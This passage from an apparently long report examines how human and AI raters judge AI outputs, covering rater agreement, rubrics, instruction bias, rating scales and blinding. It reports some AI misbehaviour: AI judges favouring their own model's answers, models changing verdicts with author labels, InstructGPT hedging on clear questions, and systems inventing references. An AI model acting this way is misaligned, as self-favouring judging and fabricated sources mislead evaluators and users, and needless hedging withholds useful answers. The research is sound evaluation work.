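Two studies from 2026 found considerable disagreement even among trained raters with detailed guidelines. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students practised in class for a semester and then labelled sentences from 22 TED talks, with two students labelling each talk. They first decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation, then whether it expressed a feeling, a judgement of someone's character or behaviour, or an appreciation of a thing.

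On the first question, kappa was above 0.5 in only four of the eleven subject areas. On the type of evaluation, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from -0.04 to 0.54. One student labelled a speaker's remark, "I think it's been a weird 100 years," as an appreciation, and the other labelled it as a judgement. Imamovic and colleagues favour appreciation, because a century is not a person, but concede that the speaker may also be implying a judgement of people. The guidelines did not say whether to label the explicit or the implied meaning.

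Another round of revision could have closed that gap. The students had no time in class to discuss their disagreements and revise their labels, so the study shows the limits of training and detailed guidelines, but not of the full cycle. Some of the students' agreement may also have been misleading. Their agreement on what counted as an evaluation was among the highest for talks on entertainment, but when the team added a senior researcher's labels, agreement for those talks was among the lowest. Either the students shared a misunderstanding or the researcher's view was unusual.

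Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, tested their guidelines before the main round of labelling. Ten professional raters first labelled about 50 items for each of seven tasks. The team collected the raters' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each of 1,500 items per task, without seeing one another's labels.

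| Task | Possible labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Billing scenarios | 31 | 0.84 |
| Medical entities | 22 | 0.82 |
| Product images | 24 | 0.81 |
| Image attributes | 3 | 0.59 |
| Relevance of text to image | 3 | 0.56 |
| Social text | 15 | 0.45 |
| Privacy of disease information | 2 | 0.39 |

Agreement, measured by kappa, was highest on the three tasks with more than 20 labels and lowest on the task with only two. The same raters, after the same preparation, reached a kappa of only 0.56 when deciding whether a text was relevant to an image, which is probably more like rating a chatbot's answer than sorting bills is.

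Ke and colleagues overstate the effect of the clarification stage when they write that it ensures any remaining disagreement reflects genuine difficulty. A pilot of 50 items can easily miss a gap in the rules that matters for a few of the other items, and professional raters also make mistakes. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a careful pilot is enough to secure high agreement on every task.

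### Expert rubrics

The most detailed guidelines now in use are rubrics that experts write for individual items. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria for judging a model's replies. Each criterion covers one feature of a reply, and the grader decides whether the reply meets it. That should leave less room for interpretation than an overall score from 1 to 5.

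Physicians still disagree about whether replies meet HealthBench's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported agreement of between 55 and 75 per cent. The paper analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of reply and criterion, and finds that they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The physicians marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, which is fair on Landis and Koch's scale. These judgements cover only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so agreement on the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation could be higher or lower.

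Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. The criterion physicians were applying explained only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variation in whether they disagreed. Missing information seemed to matter more than medical uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4 per cent where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2 per cent where there was neither problem. But these categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

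The physician study concludes that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much. Its data can't fully support this, because every physician used a rubric. The analysis compares some criteria with others, whereas Röttger and colleagues compared detailed guidelines with almost no guidelines. Rubrics may already have raised agreement well above what physicians would reach without them.

OpenAI's 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, goes further in refining its criteria. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, it has 525 cases, each with its own rubric. Three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated the rubrics over three phases. The abstract does not report how often physicians agree when they apply the finished rubrics.

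That figure is easy to confuse with agreement about the rubrics themselves. For *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals to write objective criteria, meaning that a majority of readers should agree on whether a response satisfies them. Independent experts endorsed 93.9 per cent of the criteria as valid. But when two experts used the criteria to grade responses to 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.589. Lawyers can agree that a good answer should explain the main risk and still disagree about whether a particular answer does. The definition of "objective" is undemanding, since a criterion on which six readers in ten agree would pass.

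Agreement can be much higher. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports written by AI agents, pairs of PhD-level raters decided whether a report satisfied a criterion fully, partially or not at all. Their kappa was 0.841 over 3,695 judgements, before a third rater settled the disagreements. This shows that experts can apply a rubric consistently, though all the judgements came from just 12 reports, so the result may not hold for a wider range. A satisfied criterion counts as a point the report covers, and raters can probably agree on coverage more easily than on whether a doctor's reply is cautious enough.

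*FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests AI models on long financial tasks, reports a correlation of 0.986 between graders who used the same rubric, though correlation does not measure exact agreement. The remaining disagreements were rarely about whether the numbers were right and mostly about whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain. Giving an LLM judge the rubric raised its correlation with the experts' grades from 0.204 to 0.627. Because the experts had used the same rubric, this shows that the judge graded more like them, but does not establish whether the rubric captures good financial work.

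OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare work by people and by models, without labels showing who had made it. The graders ranked whole pieces of work and explained their choices, and the paper describes no list of criteria for them to score one by one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between graders was 70.8 per cent, with half credit when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Two graders who picked winners at random and never declared a tie would score 50 per cent.

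The team reports no kappa or alpha because it considers them less directly applicable to ordered scores, although both have weighted versions for such scores. Agreement was highest for the least capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. If that pattern continues, experts will agree less often about newer models, and agreement figures from 2025 will be too high for them.

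## Can the instructions themselves bias the ratings?

Guidelines can make raters agree more while also biasing them all in the same direction. This instruction bias is a systematic shift in judgements caused by the wording, examples or scale in the guidelines. Because it affects all the raters, it does not lower kappa and may raise it.

Suppose the clinic's guidelines illustrate a good answer with a bulleted list. Chatbot A usually writes in bullets and chatbot B in paragraphs, so all three nurses might give A an extra half point, which could decide which chatbot wins. If the guidelines instead raised both chatbots' ratings by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but more answers would reach the score of 4 that the clinic requires for approval. The most direct way to detect either effect is to have similar raters judge the same items under different instructions.

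### Examples that people imitate

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) coined the term "instruction bias" in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. They studied 14 datasets used to test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading instructions with a few examples, and the team looked for the most common word pattern in each set of examples. On average, 72.7 per cent of a dataset's examples shared one pattern. The same patterns appeared in 60.5 per cent of the questions the crowdworkers wrote.

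In one dataset, which tests whether models know how long events last, all three examples shown to crowdworkers contained the words "how long". So did 87.6 per cent of the test questions, although the crowdworkers could have asked about "the duration of" an event instead. Some of this repetition comes from the task. When Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions about duration, 38 per cent of the questions used "how long" when the students saw no examples, compared with 68 per cent when they did. On a second task the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. The samples were small, but the examples increased repetition in both tasks.

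The team then trained models on seven of the datasets and scored them separately on questions with and without the dominant pattern. The smaller models averaged 56.4 out of 100 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest, while the larger ones averaged 54.8 and 53.4. For BART, another model family, the gap was about five points at both sizes. Parmar and colleagues conclude that the repeated patterns make models look more capable than they are.

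Questions with the pattern might be easier, but one result suggests that this is not the whole explanation. On a dataset of numerical questions, a model trained only on questions with the pattern scored 31.8 on questions without it, compared with 78.9 after training on the full dataset. All these models are much weaker than current ones, which may depend less on familiar wording.

The crowdworkers in this study wrote data and did not judge outputs. Someone inventing a question can copy a phrase from an example, which a nurse choosing a score from 1 to 5 cannot do. The finding would apply directly only if the clinic paid people to make up patients' questions, and both chatbots might then face an unusually narrow test.

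There is some evidence that examples also influence people who assess existing text. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, workers who saw whole phrases marked in the examples marked more words themselves. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, describe a hypothetical case in which this could favour one system. A researcher who has spent months reading a model's output picks a few sentences to illustrate formal writing, and unintentionally picks ones that resemble the model's. Raters then compare every sentence with those. The scenario is plausible, but they did not test it.

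### Leading questions and rules

Schoch and colleagues also invented examples of leading wording. "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" presupposes that A is more fluent, while a neutral question would ask how the two compare. Guidelines might state that a sentence ending in a full stop is more formal than one ending in an exclamation mark. If the researcher's own model never uses exclamation marks, this rule favours it and may reveal which result the researcher hopes for. Schoch and colleagues had few real questions to examine, because only 8 of the 51 human evaluations in their sample reported the wording.

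Survey researchers have measured the effects of question wording for decades. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites the finding that people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or "allow" them. Wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. The clinic should therefore take more care in wording a question about whether an answer is kind than one about whether it names the right dose.

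*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that raters gave different answers to two questions that should be logically equivalent. The team wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and comments in online forums. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of raters, who did not see the rule, said whether each item had each feature, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The researchers tested each rule on 2,000 items, with 20 raters per item in each group.

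Raters who considered only the features more often gave answers that amounted to a violation. On average, the share who did so was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8 per cent of the items. For comments, the only text in the experiment, the figure was 3.5 per cent, which is no more than chance could produce at the threshold the team used. The effect may therefore be weaker for chatbot answers than for photographs of meals.

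Several simple explanations did not account for the difference. It persisted when the first group learned the general purpose of the question, for example that it concerned whether a meal was healthy. Raters who gave their verdict before considering the features did not differ significantly from those who gave it afterwards. Asking whether the rule was broken or followed also made no significant difference, so positive and negative wording do not always matter as much as Schoch and colleagues fear. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone.

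This matters for rubrics such as HealthBench's. Physicians write the criteria, a language model judges whether a reply meets each one, and the score combines those judgements. Physicians might reach a different overall verdict if asked directly whether the reply was safe to send to a patient. Neither method is automatically more objective. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that splitting a judgement into factual questions can create "a false promise of objectivity".

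What raters do before they start can also change their scores. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate how harmful ambiguous social media posts were. First, 60 of them read about a public dispute and discussed their own experience of the issue with a chatbot, which turned the conversation into a short personal narrative. These 60 gave the posts an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 from the others, and agreed less with one another than the others did.

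Munir and colleagues concede that raters may have been trying to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but consider this less likely because agreement fell. However, agreement would also fall if only some raters did this. The team chose posts where background was likely to matter, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material.

### The order and layout of the items

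Guidelines can also favour an output by how they introduce it. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) gives the example of guidelines that tell raters they will see a human-written reference summary first, followed by three AI summaries. Raters may assume that the reference is the best and judge the others by how closely they resemble it. The guidelines also reveal that a human wrote the reference, which defeats any blinding. The paper recommends showing all four summaries in random order.

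Earlier items can also influence the ratings of later ones. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), people rated the emotion in utterances presented either in context or in random order. The two sets of ratings differed significantly, and raters agreed more when the order was random. The random-order ratings are not necessarily more accurate, since a listener may need context to recognise sarcasm or distress.

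*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 44,900 ratings of 3,000 tweets to measure how much such choices matter. People had labelled the tweets for offensive language and hate speech using five versions of the same task. Across these versions, the share of tweets with each label had a standard deviation of 2.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The random selection of 3,000 tweets would produce a standard deviation of less than one point. A study that used one version and reported only the sampling error would therefore seem more precise than it was.

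The team also had seven language models label the tweets under 12 task designs, with the same definitions each time. The designs varied which label came first, whether tweets appeared singly or in groups of six, and whether the model had to state its confidence. Median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. Showing six tweets at once reduced the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 points. The models varied about twice as much between designs as people did, so these figures are not a suitable estimate of the effect on human raters. But they show that a rater can be consistent under one set of instructions and still answer differently under another reasonable set.

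### The choice of scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. The items included summaries, moral choices and answers to open-ended questions. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same judgement as 7 out of 10. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, a statistic for numerical scores that equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

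| Scale | Reliability of the students' average scores | Agreement between students' and models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

The students' averages were highly reliable on all three scales, but their agreement with the models varied more. A team that wanted to show its LLM judge matched human opinion could therefore get a better result by choosing the 0–5 scale, though that scale wasn't best for every kind of item. On MT-bench, the collection of chatbot conversations, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale (0.570, versus 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100). Such differences are uncertain because each benchmark supplied only 25 items.

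The reliability figures are also for the average of 12 people's scores. They imply that a single student's scores had a reliability of about 0.65 on the 0–5 scale and 0.57 on the 0–10 scale, so researchers with two or three raters should not expect values above 0.9. The experiment measured agreement between people and models, so it does not establish which scale makes either group's ratings more accurate.

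### Ranking the criteria

Guidelines often tell raters which quality to prioritise when two conflict. OpenAI changed this priority partway through its work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters prioritised helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

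Suppose a user asks for a persuasive advertisement for a useless slimming pill. One model writes a lively advertisement, and the other explains that the pill does not work. A rater following the training instructions should probably prefer the first response, while a rater following the evaluation instructions should prefer the second. Raters could be equally impartial in both phases and agree perfectly within each, yet choose a different winner in each phase.

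Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first during training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, and they left those decisions for later work. They describe the evaluation priorities as "what we really care about". Changing the priorities after training probably did not help InstructGPT, since the team tested it against a different standard from the one it had trained on. Raters still preferred its outputs 85 per cent of the time over those of the older GPT-3. But that figure measures quality under OpenAI's order of priorities, and a different order could have produced a different figure.

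The evaluation guidelines also included an exception, which told raters to choose the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Someone had to decide how much falsehood a helpful answer could contain, and that decision could not be derived from the outputs or an agreement statistic. This illustrates Douglas's point that people who design a procedure build values into it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases.

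Such choices can affect a model's behaviour as well as its score. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with fairly clear answers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have rewarded hedging in general, which would have taught the model to hedge. The team did not test this by training a second model on ratings collected without that instruction.

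### Can readers check the guidelines?

Defenders of detailed guidelines can reply that raters without them also have priorities. One nurse may care most about accuracy and another about tone, and neither has to say so. Written guidelines at least make the priorities visible. OpenAI published its exception for helpful but slightly less truthful answers, so a reader who thinks helpfulness never excuses a false statement can identify the rule they reject. This is a strong reason to write guidelines, but only if researchers publish them.

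Ruan and colleagues collected 3,233 papers from three major language-processing conferences held between 2020 and 2022, and identified 677 that involved human evaluation. Only 202 of these (29.84 per cent) released their rater guidelines. Four students checked the 227 sets of guidelines in those papers and found defects in 77.09 per cent. The team sorted the defects into eight types and made up most of the examples below to illustrate them.

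| Type of defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ethical issues | Raters judge film reviews without learning whether the reviewers consented or are anonymous. |
| Unconscious bias | Raters have to say how many points higher system A is than system B. |
| Ambiguous definition | A summary must be faithful to "the source", which could mean the document or common knowledge. |
| Unclear rating | Raters score the quality of a website without criteria or a defined scale. |
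| Edge cases | Raters choose from a list of error types, with no option for an error that fits none of them. |
| Prior knowledge | Raters judge the use of a programming technique that nobody has explained to them. |
| Inflexible instructions | Raters score a summary sentence by sentence, even for how well the whole text fits together. |
| Others | The guidelines are incomplete. |

The most common defects were ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings, which are more likely to make raters inconsistent than to favour a particular system. The 77 per cent figure therefore does not mean that three quarters of the guidelines were biased in that way. Whether something is a defect can also depend on the raters and the purpose of the evaluation. A specialist term may confuse a crowdworker but not an anaesthesiologist. In one real set of guidelines, the researchers described choosing the better image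 caption as the rater's "subjective judgement", and the students marked the guidelines as ambiguous and unclear. Röttger and colleagues would accept that openness in a survey of people's preferences. However, the guidelines also defined better captions as more descriptive or figurative, so they mixed a request for opinions with a standard for judging captions.

The proposed correction for the ethical defect in the film review example is a statement that the reviews are anonymised, came with the users' consent and "have been stripped of personally identifiable information". Adding it changes only the guidelines. If a review still mentions the writer's employer and home town, the statement would correct the defect without making the writer any safer. Raters also could not confirm that the reviewers had consented. The statement is useful if someone has done the work it describes, but it does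 not show that they have.

Publication is also limited because readers can dispute a stated priority but cannot tell from the text how strongly an example or question influenced the raters. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each crowdworker a different random selection of examples. Doing the same with raters would make the examples less likely to push everyone in one direction. Agreement might then fall, because the examples' influence would vary between raters.

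The clinic could test its own guidelines in a similar way by recruiting six more nurses and randomly assigning three to guidelines that put accuracy first and three to guidelines that put reassurance first. All six would judge the same answers. If chatbot A won clearly in both groups, the clinic could be more confident that its choice of priority had not decided the result. If the two groups favoured different chatbots, more raters or a higher kappa would not resolve the question, and the clinic would have to decide which quality its patients need most.

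## Does knowing who wrote an output change its rating?

Even with fair guidelines, blinding improves ratings only if knowing the source would have changed them. Several experiments show that knowing the source can change ratings, sometimes by a lot. Two recent studies found no reliable effect, though neither could rule out a moderate one. Most of the evidence comes from people comparing human work with AI work, whereas many evaluations compare one AI model with another.

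### How to test for the effect

Suppose the clinic asks its nurses to choose between chatbot A's answers and answers from its own doctors, with the names showing. If the nurses prefer the doctors' answers, those answers may be better, or the nurses may trust doctors more. To find out, the clinic could randomly assign nurses to three groups that all judge the same answers. One group sees no labels, one sees true labels, and the third sees false labels that swap the doctors and the chatbot.

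The unlabelled group's choices show which answers the nurses prefer on the text alone, provided that the style doesn't reveal the source. The difference between that group and the group with true labels is the effect of showing the labels, which the clinic needs to know when deciding whether to hide them. The difference between the groups with true and false labels is the effect of swapping the labels. This second difference tends to be larger, because the chatbot's answers lose the AI label and gain the human one at the same time.

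Raters who aren't told the source of an output may still form their own beliefs about it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, then named their favourite. After adjusting for differences between people and between pictures, the study found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. They may have taken their enjoyment as a sign of a human artist, or they may have enjoyed a picture more because they already believed a person had made it, even though nobody had told them the source.

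### People and AI models judging the same passages

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran the three-group experiment with literary passages. They took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people each read five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the style. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

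| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people had a small but statistically significant preference for GPT-4's passages. With true labels, GPT-4's share fell by 7.5 points and the preference disappeared, so a team's conclusion would have depended on whether it blinded its raters.

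Queneau's fame may explain some of the effect on people. The human label named Queneau and the translator, while the other label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar shift, but they used only AI models as raters.

All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. For one pair of passages imitating Cockney, a London dialect, the models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times with swapped ones. Their stated reasons changed too. One model praised the translator's phonetic spelling under the human label, while another called it "nearly incomprehensible" under the AI label. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model judged impartially.

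People seemed to resist the labels when they could check an answer against a clear rule. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. People chose this version 12 times out of 31 with true labels, but only 6 times out of 33 when the label said that a human had written it. The samples are too small to show that the human label made people stricter, but there is no sign that it made them more lenient. The models did become more lenient, choosing the faulty version 11 times out of 38 with true labels and 23 times out of 36 with swapped labels.

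### Labels on flawed arguments

Labels can sway judgements even when there is a correct answer. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how logical 32 comments on news articles were. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. The team randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions, and each person saw the same label on every comment.

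| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. Without a label, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than flawed ones, but with the human label the gap was only about half a point. The human label mainly raised the ratings of flawed comments, so raters became much worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

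People who saw either of the first two labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically. They were no less confident in their ratings than people who saw the other labels, so asking raters how confident they were would not have revealed the problem.

Ratings under the AI label were close to those with no label, so people in this experiment favoured work labelled as human rather than marking down work labelled as AI. That would distort a comparison between doctors and a chatbot, but it would not obviously favour one chatbot over another. Nahar and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings hardly changed with the label. These models are newer than most of those that Haverals and Martin tested, but the task was also different, so the contrast does not show that newer models are generally unaffected by labels.

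### When the source is part of the question

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as apology letters, news reports and diary entries, and to rate the supposed author's trustworthiness, competence and likability. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and asked the same questions again. AI had in fact written all the texts.

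Ratings fell more as the percentage increased. Ratings of trustworthiness and likability fell most for texts meant to maintain a relationship, such as a letter of thanks. One participant wrote of the apology letter, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere".

This reaction is not necessarily a bias, because participants were rating the author, and whether someone wrote their own apology is relevant to how sincere they are. It would have been a bias if participants had rated the letter's grammar lower. The design may also have exaggerated the effect, because asking the same questions straight after revealing AI use invites people to change their answers.

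### Two studies that found no effect

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested whether author labels change how people rate very short stories. Each of 254 people read one of two stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some saw it credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some to Claude, and some saw no author line. They rated the story's creativity, enjoyment and originality, and their willingness to recommend it, which were combined into a score from 1 to 7. The average score was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences were not statistically significant.

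The labels did affect how long people thought the author had spent on a story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. So people can accept that a machine produced a story in minutes without rating it much lower.

However, the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human label's advantage over the AI label runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points. The true effect could be a slight disadvantage, zero, or an advantage large enough to decide a close comparison.

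The label's effect also varied with readers' views of AI, which the average did not show. People with negative views of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, while people with positive views showed little or no such reluctance. In a large and varied group, differences like this can partly cancel out, but the clinic has only three nurses, who might all have similar views of AI.

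The other null result comes from a hospital in Israel, where five physicians rated AI answers to difficult questions about their own patients (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*). They first put 25 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical system, and rated the 75 answers knowing which system had produced each. They then submitted 25 new questions. Researchers obtained 75 answers from the same systems, wrote another 25 themselves without AI, and gave all of them a similar length, layout and style. The physicians rated all 100 answers without knowing the source.

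The median rating of the AI answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). This is useful evidence from real medical questions, and it counts against a very large effect. But the stages differed in more than blinding:

- The physicians asked different questions in each stage, and one set may have been easier to answer well.
- In the first stage they questioned the systems themselves, with up to ten attempts per question. In the second they received answers that someone else had obtained.
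- Only the second set of answers had a standard format.

Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of knowing the source. For example, 99 per cent of the genuine references in the first stage were relevant to the case, compared with 86 per cent in the second. If the physicians noticed, the better answers in the first stage might have offset a lower opinion of AI. The effective sample is also smaller than 150, because the same five people gave all the ratings and each has their own rating habits. The team calculated that it could detect a difference of about half a point if ratings varied by a typical amount, but that calculation treats the ratings as independent.

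In the blinded stage, physicians knew that one answer in each set of four came from a person, but not which one. They rated the researchers' answers higher than the AI answers for reliability, clarity and new information, although the overall scores did not differ significantly. This result, which unblinded ratings could not have produced, shows that raters who prefer human work are not always responding to a label.

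### Satisfaction and false references

Ben Shitrit and colleagues also checked the references in the answers and found that 22 per cent of those from the AI systems did not exist. The figure was about 65 per cent for GPT-o1 and zero for OpenEvidence, yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all three systems, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to reference quality, whether or not the physicians knew the source of the answers.

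The team suspects automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A simpler explanation is that the physicians did not look the references up. Their questionnaire had eight statements, on such things as relevance, clarity and length, and none concerned whether the sources were real. Hiding a system's name does not help a rater notice an invented reference. The study did not assess whether the medical advice was correct, so the physicians may have been right to be satisfied with some answers despite the false references. The systems are also old now, and current ones may invent fewer references.

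### One AI model against another

Two experiments with people kept the AI model the same and changed how it was described. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered participants two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw energy ratings, the 68 who chose the efficient three-star model reported lower satisfaction and quality than the 105 who chose the five-star one. Median quality was 5.00 compared with 5.33. Klesel and Messer attribute this to expectations, as with a placebo. That is plausible, but participants picked their own model, and people who care more about energy use may also be harder to please.

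In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) avoided that problem by assigning labels at random. They had 403 American adults debate with GPT-4o, which they introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the debate, participants who saw the Chinese label trusted the model's intentions slightly less but trusted its competence just as much. Afterwards, the two groups had changed their opinions by similar amounts and did not differ significantly in how objective they found the model.

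Both experiments used invented names, so they do not measure what raters think of OpenAI or Google. A nurse who uses one chatbot every day may have much stronger expectations of it than anyone had of DiscoveryAI. Participants also answered questions about a conversation they had just had, and did not compare two answers side by side.

In 2023, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* reported that real model names strongly influenced every model tested as a judge. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude score blog posts under true and false author labels. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post.

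However, hiding the names does not always remove bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI judges rank answers to 200 medical questions, including answers from their own model. With names hidden, the judges' bias towards their own model averaged 1.24 places, so they evidently preferred something in the answers themselves. Revealing the names reduced the bias by 0.09 places.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two AI models' answers, shows the models' names only after each vote. It also discards votes in which a model reveals its identity (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). Even with this blinding, users' standards have changed over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.71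 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Studies of blinding should therefore collect blinded and unblinded ratings over the same period, or a change in standards could be mistaken for an effect of the names.

### When blinding matters most

Whether to blind raters depends first on what the ratings are for. If the clinic wants to know which chatbot writes better answers, the name is irrelevant and the nurses should not see it. If it wants to know whether patients will trust an answer labelled with a chatbot's name, the patients in the study should see that name, because patients will see it in practice.

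Among evaluations of quality, the case for blinding is strongest when some outputs come from people and others from AI, because the largest effects on human raters have appeared there. It is also stronger when raters cannot easily check what they are judging. Readers could see a forbidden letter regardless of the label, but many missed a fallacy when they believed a person had written it. Mistakes in medical advice are probably more like the fallacy, because an answer can sound sensible and still contain a serious one.

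Blinding also matters more when the result is close. In the clinic's original comparison, chatbot A won 57 questions and chatbot B won 35. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, true labels moved about 7 choices in every 100. If brand names had the same effect in B's favour, A would still win by 50 to 42, but a 49 to 43 win for A would become a 50 to 42 win for B. Real brand names could affect nurses much less, but removing the names takes the clinic far less work than measuring their effect.

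## Does removing the name hide the source?

Removing a chatbot's name from an answer hides the source only if raters cannot work it out from the answer. In one clinical study, raters recognised almost every chatbot answer, while in another they did little better than chance. Software can now identify the companies behind some AI texts almost without error.

The clinic's nurses might notice that one chatbot writes twice as much as the other, puts key phrases in bold or ends every answer by offering more help. A nurse who uses chatbot A every day may recognise it at once from these habits. A nurse who has never used it may still notice two styles after 30 answers. They would not know the makers' names, but a bad early answer could lower their opinion of every later answer in the same style.

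### Two panels with very different results

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians at the drug information centre of a German university hospital. They used 70 real questions, nearly all from other physicians and about particular patients. They removed any sentence in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI, labelled the two answers to each question A and B in random order, and gave them to three doctors to rate. Two of the doctors identified ChatGPT's answer in all 70 cases, and the third did so in 69.

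The team did not investigate how raters recognised ChatGPT's answers, but length alone would have been a good guide. ChatGPT's median answer was 186 words long, compared with 77 for the physicians. About three quarters of the physicians' answers had 125 words or fewer, and about three quarters of ChatGPT's had 122 or more. The raters also saw the two answers together, so they only had to decide which one looked more like a chatbot's.

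All three raters preferred the physicians' answers, in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, and Krippendorff's alpha for this preference was 0.943. This agreement is less impressive than it would normally be, because three raters who always recognised ChatGPT and voted against it would agree just as well. Krichevsky and colleagues concede that there was "de facto unblinding", which may have led raters to find the faults they expected.

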